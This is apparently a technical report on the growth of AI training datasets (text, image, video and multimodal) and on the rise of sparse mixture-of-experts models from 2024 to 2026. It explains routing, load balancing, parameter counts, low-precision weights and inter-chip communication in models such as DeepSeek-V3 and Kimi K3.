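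Developers also disclose less than they used to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish token counts for their leading models. Moonshot gave totals for its K2 models, but *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* notes that the company did not disclose the training datasets of the much larger Kimi K3 at its launch in July 2026. The published totals therefore show a plateau of 30 to 45 trillion tokens only among developers that report them, and developers with more compute could be using far more.

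### How much text is left

Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Our World in Data cites the paper but warns only that useful material could run out within the next few decades.

The early end of that range depended on rapid growth continuing. Starting from Qwen3's dataset, growth of 3.7 times a year would have brought the largest datasets to 300 trillion tokens in December 2026, and growth of 2.6 times a year would do so in the summer of 2027. Near the end of 2026, the largest dataset with a published size is about 15 percent of the estimated stock. If the record kept growing as slowly as it has since Qwen3, it would not reach 300 trillion tokens until the late 2030s.

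Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to about four passes through a dataset are nearly as good as the same amount of new text. Four passes through 300 trillion tokens would allow training on 1,200 trillion, which would postpone the limit by only 13 to 17 months at the growth rates above.

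Some developers already repeat data. Meta's Galactica, a 2022 model for scientific text, had 120 billion parameters and a dataset of 110 billion tokens. Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute implies that Meta trained it on about 440 billion tokens, or four passes through the dataset. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 32B for 1.5 passes. Most of the largest recent runs have repeated little data. DeepSeek trained its largest model on 33 trillion tokens from a corpus of more than 32 trillion, or about one pass on average.

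High-quality text is much scarcer than text in general. K2-Horizon's highest tier of web text has less than a trillion tokens, and four passes through it would supply under a fifth of a 22-trillion-token training run. Developers must fill the rest with lower-quality web pages, other kinds of sources or synthetic text. Very long documents are scarcer still. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a search for training documents of up to a million tokens. Several of the length groups at the extremes had few or no documents, and about 73 percent of the 188.5 billion tokens collected were examples written for fine-tuning.

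Training on rewritten versions of good text can improve a model more than repeating the original text, and Moonshot used synthetic data for this purpose in training *Kimi K2*. But in small-scale experiments, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found that repeated and paraphrased text both improve a model less than new text does.

Larger models may also need more natural text. The K2-Horizon team tested different data mixtures and found that mathematics and instruction examples helped small models quickly but then added little more, while web text became more valuable as models grew. The team predicted that the mixture that did best at 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst of three at 32 billion, and chose one with more web text. The predicted difference at 32 billion was only about two points on the benchmark average, and the team credits most of its improvement to new and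 more varied data, much of it synthetic.

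## Growth of image, video and multimodal training datasets

In 2012, the standard dataset for training image-recognition models had 1.3 million images. In 2025, Google described a dataset with 100 billion. When a model trains on text, images and video together, developers measure all the data in tokens rather than in images or hours of video.

### From hand labels to web captions

| Year | Dataset | Developer | Size | Source of labels |
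|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | ImageNet, contest version | US universities | 1.3 million images | People |
| 2017 | JFT-300M | Google | 300 million images | Software |
| 2018 | Instagram photos | Facebook | 3.5 billion images | Hashtags |
| 2021 | CLIP's dataset | OpenAI | 400 million pairs | Web captions |
| 2021 | ALIGN's dataset | Google | 1.8 billion pairs | Web captions |
| 2022 | LAION-5B | LAION | 5.85 billion pairs | Web captions |
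| 2022 | WebLI | Google | 10 billion pairs | Web captions |
| 2023 | CommonPool | DataComp | 12.8 billion pairs | Web captions |
| 2025 | WebLI-100B | Google | 100 billion pairs | Web captions and page titles |
| 2025 | LVD-1689M | Meta | 1.7 billion images | None |

For ImageNet, people hired online checked whether each photograph matched its label. *DINOv2* (2023) lists 1,281,167 training images for the contest version, on which AlexNet was trained, and 14.2 million for a larger version. Paying people to check billions of images would have been far too expensive, so Google's JFT-300M relied on labels that *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) describes as noisy. In 2018, Facebook trained a network to predict the hashtags that users had put on 3.5 billion public Instagram photos.

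OpenAI's CLIP was trained on images paired with captions, which describe a picture in more detail than hashtags do. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each caption. Training makes each image's numbers more similar to those of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions in the batch. The other captions serve as wrong answers, so nobody has to label the images. To classify a new picture, the user checks which of several phrases, such as "a photo of a dog", matches it best.

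OpenAI collected image-text pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 search queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). The final dataset had 400 million pairs, or about 800 per query on average, so most queries must have yielded far fewer than the cap allowed.

OpenAI kept its dataset private. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) reports that Google's ALIGN used a proprietary set of 1.8 billion image-text pairs. LAION, a German non-profit, published open alternatives, using CLIP to discard pairs whose image and text did not match. WebLI covers more than 100 languages, and about 3.4 billion of its 10 billion pairs are in English, according to *Scaling (Down) CLIP* (2024).

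### Training without captions

Meta's DINO models learn from images alone, without captions. They are trained to give similar outputs for several crops of the same image. Developers still have to choose the images, because a random sample of the web contains too much of some subjects and too little of others.

For DINOv2, Meta started with 1.2 billion web images and kept those that resembled pictures in smaller, carefully chosen datasets, according to *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026). The resulting dataset had 142 million images. Based on the counts in *DINOv2*, about 112 million came from ImageNet or were chosen for their similarity to it. The model used no labels, but it depended heavily on ImageNet, which people had sorted by hand.

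For *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They clustered similar images and sampled across the clusters so that common subjects would not dominate, which left 1.689 billion images. They then added images similar to those in selected datasets, and some existing public datasets. In a shorter test, the final mixture did better than the raw pool on all five benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 84.8 to 87.2 percent on ImageNet and from 70.1 to 87.0 percent on iNaturalist, which tests recognition of plant and animal species.

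Siméoni and colleagues also relied on ImageNet. They trained their model for a million steps with 4,096 images each, and a tenth of the steps used only the 1.3 million images in ImageNet's contest version. The model therefore trained on each of those images about 320 times.

### Filtering can help more than adding data

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, set up a controlled comparison of image datasets. They collected 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl and trained the same CLIP model on different selections from them. Every run processed 12.8 billion examples, so smaller selections were repeated more often:

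| Selection | Pairs | Passes | ImageNet (%) | Average of 38 tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.8 billion | 1 | 72.3 | 62.1 |
| LAION's filter | 1.3 billion | about 10 | 75.5 | 63.6 |
| Best 30 percent by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 3.4 | 76.4 | 65.0 |
| Best 30 percent, and similar to ImageNet | 1.4 billion | 9 | 79.2 | 66.3 |

The best selection used 11 percent of the pool. The model trained on it beat a larger model that scored 78.5 percent on ImageNet after training on LAION's data with nine times the compute. When Gadre and colleagues picked pairs at random, larger subsets always did better, so repeating the data in a smaller subset does not explain the gain. But the filter used for the best selection favoured pictures that looked like ImageNet's, so the ImageNet score probably overstates the general improvement. The average over all 38 tests rose by 4.2 points, compared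 with 6.9 on ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of a much larger dataset. They trained models on 1, 10 or 100 billion pairs from the web, removing harmful images and personal information but not filtering for quality or language. Each model processed 100 billion examples in total, so the smallest dataset was repeated 100 times and the largest was used once. The table gives error rates for their largest model:

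| Test | 1 billion (%) | 10 billion (%) | 100 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| COCO (finding an image's caption) | 48.6 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| Dollar Street (where a household photo was taken) | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| GeoDE (which country a photo of an object is from) | 56.9 | 50.2 | 47.6 |

Increasing the dataset from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no statistically significant difference on standard benchmarks, but it did on tests of cultural diversity. Performance also improved more in less common languages than in common ones. Telugu, for example, makes up only 0.036 percent of the data, or about 3.6 million pairs in the 10-billion set and 36 million in the 100-billion set.

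Filtering with CLIP improved results on Western-centred tests, as it had in DataComp, but hurt results on cultural diversity. The value of a larger or cleaner dataset therefore depends on the test. More data did not fix every imbalance. The models matched random ImageNet pictures with "male" rather than "female" about 85 percent of the time at every dataset size. Wang and colleagues trained only models of up to about 600 million parameters, but they argue that a lack of capacity would have hurt performance on rare cultural concepts first, and that performance kept improving.

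### Broken links and the LAION withdrawal

Public image datasets mostly consist of captions and links, and many of the links no longer work. Gadre and colleagues found about 88 billion distinct pairs of links and captions in Common Crawl's archives from 2014 to 2022. They tried to download about 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion. Removing unsafe material and copies of test images left about 13.1 billion. *Nomic Embed Vision* (2024) reports obtaining only 1.5 billion of the 2 billion images in a filtered set based on DataComp.

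LAION withdrew its datasets in December 2023 after researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and the Stanford researchers. Those links account for almost none of the drop from the original 5.85 billion pairs. The withdrawal left researchers without an official copy for eight months, but DataComp's larger pool remained available, and companies with their own web crawls did not depend on LAION.

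### Video datasets

| Year | Dataset or model | Developer | Clips or videos | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Kinetics-400 | DeepMind | about 300,000 | about 830 |
| 2019 | HowTo100M | Inria and others | 136 million | about 134,000 |
| 2024 | Movie Gen | Meta | about 100 million | roughly 110,000 to 440,000 |
| 2025 | Cosmos | Nvidia | about 100 million | roughly 56,000 to 1.7 million |
| 2025 | V-JEPA 2 | Meta | about 22 million | more than 1 million |

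The ranges for Movie Gen and Cosmos come from multiplying the number of clips by their shortest and longest lengths, which are 4 and 16 seconds for Movie Gen and 2 and 60 seconds for Cosmos. Nvidia started with 20 million hours of raw video for Cosmos, so its pre-training clips contain at most about 8 percent of that footage.

Video datasets developed in the same way as image datasets. People labelled the ten-second clips in Kinetics with actions such as playing the guitar. HowTo100M used the narration of instructional videos as captions, although speakers often describe something that is not on screen. For Movie Gen and Cosmos, Meta and Nvidia used models to generate the captions. The number of clips hardly changed between HowTo100M and Cosmos, but the later datasets had better captions and were filtered for picture quality and movement.

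Developers have published less about recent video generators. Alibaba says it trained Wan 2.1 (February 2025) on billions of images and videos, and Wan 2.2 (July 2025) on 83 percent more videos. OpenAI and Google did not publish dataset sizes for Sora 2 and Veo 3. Moonshot AI's 2026 models, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3, accept video as input, but *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the size of its main training stages only as token totals that combine video, images and text.

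### How many tokens are in an hour of video?

A vision model divides each frame into small square patches and turns each patch into a token, then often merges some of the tokens. *Kimi K2.5* describes averaging groups of four consecutive frames. For Kimi K3, Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes merging each block of two by two patches into one token. Suppose a model does both, views two frames a second at 448 × 448 pixels, and uses patches 14 pixels wide. For one hour of video:

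1. Two frames a second gives 7,200 frames.
2. Each frame has 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, for a total of about 7.4 million.
3. Merging blocks of four patches leaves 256 tokens per frame, or 1.84 million.
4. Averaging groups of four frames leaves 460,800 tokens.

At 128 tokens a second, an hour of video would come to 460,800 tokens, while a transcript of an hour's speech at 150 words a minute would be only about 12,000. At the same video rate, HowTo100M would come to 62 billion tokens and Nvidia's 20 million hours of raw video to 9.2 trillion. Nvidia's own figure for those 20 million hours is 9,000 trillion tokens, almost a thousand times as many, or 125,000 for each second of video. The same footage can produce very different totals because a model that generates video needs far more detail than one that answers questions about it.

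Image datasets are closer in size to text datasets when each image patch is counted as a token. Wang and colleagues shrank every picture to 224 × 224 pixels. With 14-pixel patches, each picture becomes 256 tokens, so 100 billion pictures become 25.6 trillion tokens. That is about 70 percent of the 36 trillion text tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3, although Wang and colleagues' model skipped half of the image tokens to save compute.

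### Text, images and video in one total

Meta said in April 2025 that its training data for Llama 4 contained more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video. Epoch AI lists 30 trillion for each of the three Llama 4 models, while Meta's model card gives about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. If both models were trained on the same 30 trillion tokens, Scout's training covered the data about 1.3 times and Maverick's covered about three quarters of it. Meta did not say how much of the total was text.

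Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on a further 15 trillion tokens of text and visual data. To choose the mix, it compared runs that used the same total numbers of text and visual tokens but introduced the visual data at different times. The run with 10 percent visual tokens throughout scored 43.8 on visual reasoning, compared with 39.0 for the run that added visual data only in the last fifth of training, where it made up 50 percent of the tokens. Text scores were also slightly higher with the early start.

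*Kimi K2.5* describes the proportion of visual tokens in the final run only as moderate. If it were 10 percent, the added 15 trillion tokens would include 1.5 trillion visual tokens. That would be enough for 5.9 billion images at 256 tokens each, or 3.3 million hours of video under the assumptions above.

Even a modest share of visual tokens can change how a model's training dataset compares in size with those of text-only models. If a fifth of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 45 trillion tokens were visual, it would have 36 trillion text tokens, the same as Qwen3. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting 250 billion text tokens and 50 billion multimodal tokens separately.

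Image resolution also affects the token count. According to Neurohive, Kimi K3 can process images of up to 3,584 × 3,584 pixels. With 14-pixel patches and the same merging, one such image would take up 16,384 tokens, 64 times as many as a 448 × 448 image. A developer could therefore increase its token total by using the same pictures at higher resolution.

A total can also leave out data used to train an earlier model. Moonshot started Kimi K2.5's vision encoder, the part that processes images, from Google's SigLIP, which was trained on image-text pairs from WebLI. The 15 trillion tokens do not include those pairs. Moonshot trained a new encoder from scratch for Kimi K3, so a total for that model would be more complete, but the company has released only its data collection methods, not the datasets.

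Epoch AI's database appears to count bytes as datapoints for Alibaba's M6-T. It lists 1.9 trillion datapoints, and Alibaba described the dataset for its M6 models as 1.9 terabytes of images and 292 gigabytes of text.

### Growth compared with text

The growth rate of image datasets depends heavily on the starting point. Each row below measures growth up to WebLI-100B in February 2025:

| Starting dataset | Size | Growth per year |
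|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, contest version (2012) | 1.3 million | 2.5 times |
| JFT-300M (2017) | 300 million | 2.2 times |
| Instagram photos (2018) | 3.5 billion | 1.6 times |
| CLIP's dataset (2021) | 400 million | 3.8 times |

The last rate is misleading, because CLIP's dataset was much smaller than the Instagram set from three years earlier. Measured from one record size to another, image datasets have grown 1.6 to 2.5 times a year. That is slower than Epoch AI's estimate of 3.7 times a year for language datasets, and mostly below the 2.4 to 2.9 times a year for large language models since GPT-3.

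Image datasets also grew unevenly. The largest published image-text datasets stayed between 10 and 13 billion pairs from late 2022 until WebLI-100B, which Google built for a study of fairly small models. Video datasets grew from 134,000 hours in HowTo100M to at least a million hours for V-JEPA 2, a factor of at least 1.4 a year.

### How much visual data is left?

The first version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2022) estimated that the internet held 8 to 23 trillion images and that developers would run out of them between 2030 and 2060. WebLI-100B contains about 1 percent of that total or less, but many images on the internet are private, duplicated or of little use for training.

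Common Crawl contains far fewer usable pairs than Google found. If the rest of the 88 billion pairs that Gadre and colleagues found were as easy to download and passed the same checks at the same rate, the full set would yield about 29 billion usable pairs. Google found more partly because it also accepted page titles as text, so it could use images without captions.

Video is more plentiful. YouTube has said that users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, or about 260 million hours a year. At 460,800 tokens an hour, one year of uploads would be about 120 trillion tokens, or 40 percent of the estimated stock of public text. Much of that would be redundant, since neighbouring frames are often nearly identical.

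Good examples for the later stages of training may be harder to find. When Moonshot fine-tuned Kimi K2.5, using text alone rather than a mixture of text and visual examples gave much better results on visual tasks that involved tools. The company suspects it did not have enough high-quality visual data.

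## The return of parameter growth in sparse models, 2024 to 2026

Total parameter counts began to rise again when developers switched their largest models from dense to sparse designs. Excluding early research models such as Google's Switch, the largest model with downloadable weights had 314 billion parameters in March 2024 and 2.8 trillion in July 2026. The number of parameters active for each token rose far less, from about 80 billion to 104 billion.

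### How a token passes through DeepSeek-V3

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a design that many later models follow closely. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers. Each consists of attention and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In 58 of the layers, DeepSeek split the feed-forward network into 256 routed experts and one shared expert. A token reaches such a layer as a list of 7,168 numbers and goes through four steps:

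1. **Scoring.** The router has 7,168 learned numbers for each routed expert. It multiplies them by the token's numbers, adds up the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1.
2. **Selection.** It adds a small bias to each score and picks the eight experts with the highest totals.
3. **Weighting.** It divides each chosen expert's original score, without the bias, by the sum of all eight, so that the weights add up to one.
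4. **Combination.** The eight experts process the token, and the layer adds their outputs together in proportion to the weights. It also adds the output of the shared expert, which processes every token, and the token's original numbers.

The shared expert can learn what nearly all tokens need, such as basic grammar, so the routed experts don't each have to learn it. Small experts also allow far more combinations. Mistral's Mixtral, released in December 2023, picks two of eight large experts in each layer, which gives 28 possible pairs. Picking eight of 256 small experts gives about 410 trillion possible groups.

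### Keeping the experts equally busy

Earlier sparse models used a penalty during training to discourage uneven use of the experts. A strong penalty, however, trains the router to spread tokens evenly even when that sends some of them to less suitable experts. DeepSeek-V3 instead relies mainly on the bias in step 2. After every training step, the training program lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of each underloaded expert by the same amount.

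Suppose a layer picks two experts per token, and experts A, B and C score 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55. With no bias, the router picks A and B. If B keeps receiving too many tokens, its bias falls below −0.05 after 51 steps, and the router picks C instead. The bias affects only which experts are picked. Their weights come from the original scores, so A gets 0.80/1.35, or 59 percent, and C gets 41 percent. DeepSeek kept only a very weak penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single passage. The load was even enough that no tokens had to skip a layer, as some did in Switch.

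Adjusting each expert's bias by a fixed amount is harder to tune with more experts. If the amount is too small, the load balances slowly, and if it is too large, the load swings back and forth. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 896 routed experts in each layer and picks 16 for each token, so each expert should receive one token in 56. According to Neurohive, K3's training program calculates how far each token is from selecting a given expert, then sets that expert's bias to the value at which one token in 56 would select it. Sorting these distances for millions of tokens across many machines would take too long, so the program finds the value from a histogram. The load evens out within a few steps.

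### Parameters stored and parameters used

Each of DeepSeek-V3's experts consists of three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 weights, or 44 million parameters in all. Multiplying by the number of experts and the 58 layers gives most of the model's size:

| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Parameters stored | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 654 billion | 20 billion |
| Shared experts | 3 billion | 3 billion |
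| Attention, ordinary layers and vocabulary | 14 billion | 14 billion |
| Total | 671 billion | 37 billion |

At one byte each, the model's 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB of memory. For each token, the forward pass uses only 37 billion of them and takes about 74 billion operations. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would do the same amount of arithmetic with 37 GB of weights, while a dense model with 671 billion would need about 18 times as much.

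The South Korean model A.X K2 has 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in the previous version. Its experts are the same size as DeepSeek-V3's. The 64 extra experts in each of about 60 layers added about 170 billion parameters, roughly a quarter of the new total of 688 billion. *A.X K2 Technical Report* gives 33 billion active parameters for both versions.

### From Mixtral to Kimi K3

Most figures in this table come from the developers. The LongCat-2.0 figures, except the average, come from *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), and the Mistral Large 4 figures come from Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026).

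| Date | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active | Routed experts picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% | 2 of 8 |
| March 2024 | Grok-1 | 314 billion | about 80 billion | 25% | 2 of 8 |
| March 2024 | DBRX | 132 billion | 36 billion | 27% | 4 of 16 |
| April 2024 | Arctic | 480 billion | 17 billion | 3.5% | 2 of 128 |
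| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 8 of 256 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth (announced only) | about 2 trillion | 288 billion | 14% | – |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 33 billion | 3.1% | 8 of 384 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 6 of 384 |
| June 2026 | LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | 33 to 56 billion, about 48 billion on average | 3.0% | varies |
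| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 of 896 |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% | – |

Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters, not the 56 billion its name suggests, because its eight experts share the same attention layers. LongCat-2.0's active parameter count is given as a range because it varies from token to token. In Meituan's earlier LongCat-Flash, the count varied because the router could send tokens to "experts" that return them unchanged, so easy tokens used fewer parameters. Raschka's gallery lists 52 billion active parameters for Mistral Large 4 instead of 49 billion.

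Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it, and said it was using the model to teach the smaller Llama 4 models. It then postponed the release, and never released the model. The New York Times reported in July that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor results in internal tests, and that work on it had largely stopped. With 288 billion active parameters, Behemoth would have needed nearly eight times as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V3.

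Moonshot said in its launch announcement for K3 that the largest open model had been one of its own for nine of the previous twelve months (Kimi, 2026). This matches the table, where Kimi K2 is the largest released model from July 2025 until DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) dates K3's announcement to 16 July and the release of its weights to 26 July.

No larger open model seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI, reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November with the same 2.8 trillion total and about 104 billion active parameters. Closed models could be larger, but their developers don't publish the sizes.

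### How fast did total and active parameters grow?

The growth rate up to Kimi K3 depends on the starting model, and the rate for active parameters depends on it much more:

| Starting model | Months to Kimi K3 | Growth in total parameters per year | Growth in active parameters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31 | 4.9 times | 2.2 times |
| Grok-1 | 28 | 2.6 times | 1.1 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 | 2.5 times | 1.9 times |
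| Kimi K2 | 12 | 2.7 times | 3.2 times |

Mixtral 8x7B is a poor starting point for measuring growth in the largest open models, because larger ones such as the dense Falcon-180B already existed. The other three rows give similar growth rates for total parameters, around 2.5 times a year, or a doubling every nine months. Active parameters did not follow a single rate. In the largest released model at the time, they fell from about 80 billion in Grok-1 to 33 billion in Kimi K2, then rose to 104 billion in a year.

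Most of the shift to sparser models had happened by mid-2025. The share of active parameters fell from over a quarter in Mixtral to 3 percent in Kimi K2, and has stayed between 3 and 5 percent in large models since. From Mixtral to Kimi K2, total parameters grew 22-fold, while active parameters grew only 2.5-fold. From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, active parameters grew slightly faster than total parameters.

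### Where the added parameters are

The published dimensions of the models make it possible to separate the routed experts from the parts that every token uses:

| Model | Stored in routed experts | Routed experts, used per token | Other parts, used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 654 billion | 20 billion | 17 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 1,015 billion | 21 billion | 11 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,547 billion | 24 billion | 25 billion |
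| Kimi K3 | 2,723 billion | 49 billion | 55 billion |

DeepSeek kept V3's 61 layers and width of 7,168 for V4-Pro. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, each layer has 384 routed experts instead of 256, and each expert is 3,072 units wide instead of 2,048. Each change increases the expert parameters by half. V4-Pro also has experts in every layer, while V3 has ordinary networks in its first three. Together, these changes multiply the expert parameters by 2.4, which explains nearly all the growth from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion total parameters. DeepSeek limited the extra computation by using six routed experts per token instead of eight.

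For K3, Moonshot increased the number of layers from 61 to 93 and the number of experts per layer from 384 to 896, but made each expert about a quarter smaller. K3 shrinks each token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the routed experts, then expands the result. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, gives the dimensions. Each routed expert has about 33 million parameters, so 896 experts in each of 92 layers come to 2.7 trillion. The two shared experts in each layer process all 7,168 numbers.

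*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* notes that Moonshot did not disclose the number of active parameters when it announced K3. Early reports guessed about 50 billion, which is 2.8 trillion multiplied by 16/896, the share of routed experts that each token uses. This calculation is nearly right for the routed experts, but it leaves out most of the parameters that every token uses, such as those in the attention layers and shared experts. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 104 billion active parameters.

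### Scaling laws for sparse models

The first large study of how sparse models scale, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), had discouraging results. Clark and colleagues at DeepMind varied the number of experts and the size of the underlying dense model. Adding experts lowered the loss, but by less as the underlying model grew. They extrapolated that experts would stop helping once a model used about 900 billion parameters per token with the best of the three routing methods, or about 85 billion with the other two.

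However, Clark and colleagues had trained every model on 130 billion tokens, which put large sparse models at a disadvantage because they need more data to make use of their parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), Krajewski and colleagues also varied the amount of data and the size of the experts, and found that the advantage of sparse models grows with compute. They estimated that a dense model would need 20 times as much compute to match a sparse model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, and more than 40 times to match one trained with 10²⁵, though the second figure is extrapolated a long way from small models.

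*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar et al., 2025) examined how sparse a model should be for a given training budget, testing models with up to 98 percent of their parameters inactive. As sparsity rose, the best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones, and its loss fell. Because it used less computation per token, it could train on more text. On some tasks, notably reading comprehension, sparse models did worse than dense models with the same loss, so loss alone may overstate the benefit of sparsity.

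These comparisons ignore memory use. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski et al., 2025) compares models that take up the same amount of memory, using more than 280 training runs with up to 5 billion total parameters. Its rule of thumb is that a sparse model with *n* experts, for *n* up to eight, outperforms a dense model of the same total size if it trains on *n* times as many tokens. A sparse model with eight experts uses roughly an eighth of its parameters on each token, so training it on eight times as many tokens takes a similar amount of compute. The sparse model also needs less compute to run.

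Moonshot ran its own study before building Kimi K2. It kept the active parameters constant and varied sparsity, defined as the number of routed experts divided by the number picked. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a blog post about the model, summarises the finding that more experts consistently lowered the loss at the same compute. *Kimi K2* reports that, to reach a loss of 1.5, a model with a sparsity of 48 needs less compute than one with a sparsity of

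- 8, by a factor of 1.69;
- 16, by a factor of 1.39;
- 32, by a factor of 1.15.

Each doubling of the ratio of total to active experts, from 8 up to 32, reduces training compute by 17 or 18 percent but nearly doubles the memory the model needs. Moonshot stopped at a ratio of 48, with eight of 384 experts active, because a sparser model would have been harder to train and serve.

This trade-off may explain why the share of active parameters has levelled off. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* reports that designs with up to a million tiny experts remain impractical for industrial use, because finding and reading the right weights takes too long and the matrix multiplications are too small to be efficient.

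Kimi K3 has a sparsity of 56, only slightly higher than Kimi K2's 48. If the trend in Moonshot's study continued, this increase would save about 4 percent of the compute. According to *Kimi K3*, the newer design is about 2.5 times as efficient, so it reaches the same loss with about 40 percent of the compute. Nearly all of that gain must have come from other changes, such as new attention layers and better training settings. K3's size is therefore mostly due to a larger budget for computation and memory.

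### Low-precision weights and larger servers

DeepSeek-V3 was early evidence that the scaling laws held up in a large model. DeepSeek pre-trained it with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula, less than a tenth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek nevertheless reported that DeepSeek-V3 was the strongest open base model at its release. Better data and training methods also contributed, so the result can't be attributed to sparsity alone.

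DeepSeek also did most of V3's matrix multiplications with one-byte numbers instead of the usual two-byte numbers. This halves the memory these numbers need and in theory doubles the speed. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss at two-byte precision. To keep the errors small, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in blocks of 128 and regularly added up partial results at higher precision.

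DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 store their routed experts at four bits, or half a byte, per parameter. If the rest of V4-Pro takes one byte per parameter, the whole model needs about 0.83 TB, only about a quarter more than V3 at one byte per parameter, although V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters. Both developers trained their models to work with four-bit weights in the later stages of training, which limits the loss of quality. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, K3 switched at the start of supervised fine-tuning, so the four-bit format reduces the cost of running the model but not of pre-training it.

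Servers also have more memory. DeepSeek trained V3 on servers with eight 80 GB GPUs, or 640 GB in all. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs has about 2.1 TB, enough for Kimi K3's weights, which take up roughly 1.5 TB if the parts outside the experts use two bytes per parameter. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack with fast links, and together they have about 13 TB of memory.

Mistral Large 4 suggests that training a trillion-parameter model no longer requires one of the largest computing clusters. Franzen reports that Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs. That is about 5.8 million GPU-hours, roughly twice as many as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, and Mistral's chips were faster. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral trained the model for another three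 weeks before publishing the weights.

### Communication between chips

A token's eight experts are usually on different GPUs, so at every expert layer the token has to travel to those GPUs and the results have to come back. In DeepSeek's cluster, links within a server carried 160 GB a second and links between servers only 50 GB, so DeepSeek limited each token to four servers. Each number in a token's vector takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back. The forward pass therefore sends up to 86 KB per token between servers in each layer, or up to about 5 MB over 58 layers.

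Communication would have added about as much time as the computation itself took, so DeepSeek did most of it while computing. It processed two groups of tokens at once, computing on one while the other was in transit. This required custom software and 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU.

For V4, DeepSeek removed the four-server limit and reorganised the work across chips. Kimi K3 picks twice as many experts as Kimi K2 but sends each one half as many numbers, so both Kimi models send 57,344 numbers per token in each layer, before any savings from experts that share a chip.

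K3's training software copies the most heavily used experts to other GPUs until each GPU has exactly the same number of tokens to process, so that the busiest GPU doesn't delay the rest. According to Neurohive, Moonshot proved that this is always possible if each GPU has room for as many copies as it has experts of its own. When K3 is spread over 64 GPUs, each GPU has 14 experts per layer, so room for 14 copies is always enough.

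Very large sparse models can also be unstable during training. DeepSeek linked sudden rises in V4's loss to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. It reduced the problem by updating the router out of sync with the rest of the network, but does not fully understand why this works. In K3, Moonshot rescaled the experts' combined output and added a function that limits very large values inside the experts.

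### Serving many users, or one

Sparse models need many users to run efficiently, because a GPU has to read an expert's weights from memory whether it uses them for one token or hundreds. In DeepSeek-V3, each routed expert receives one token in 32, so giving every expert 256 tokens requires a batch of 8,192 tokens. Kimi K3 would need a batch of 14,336, and a dense model only 256.

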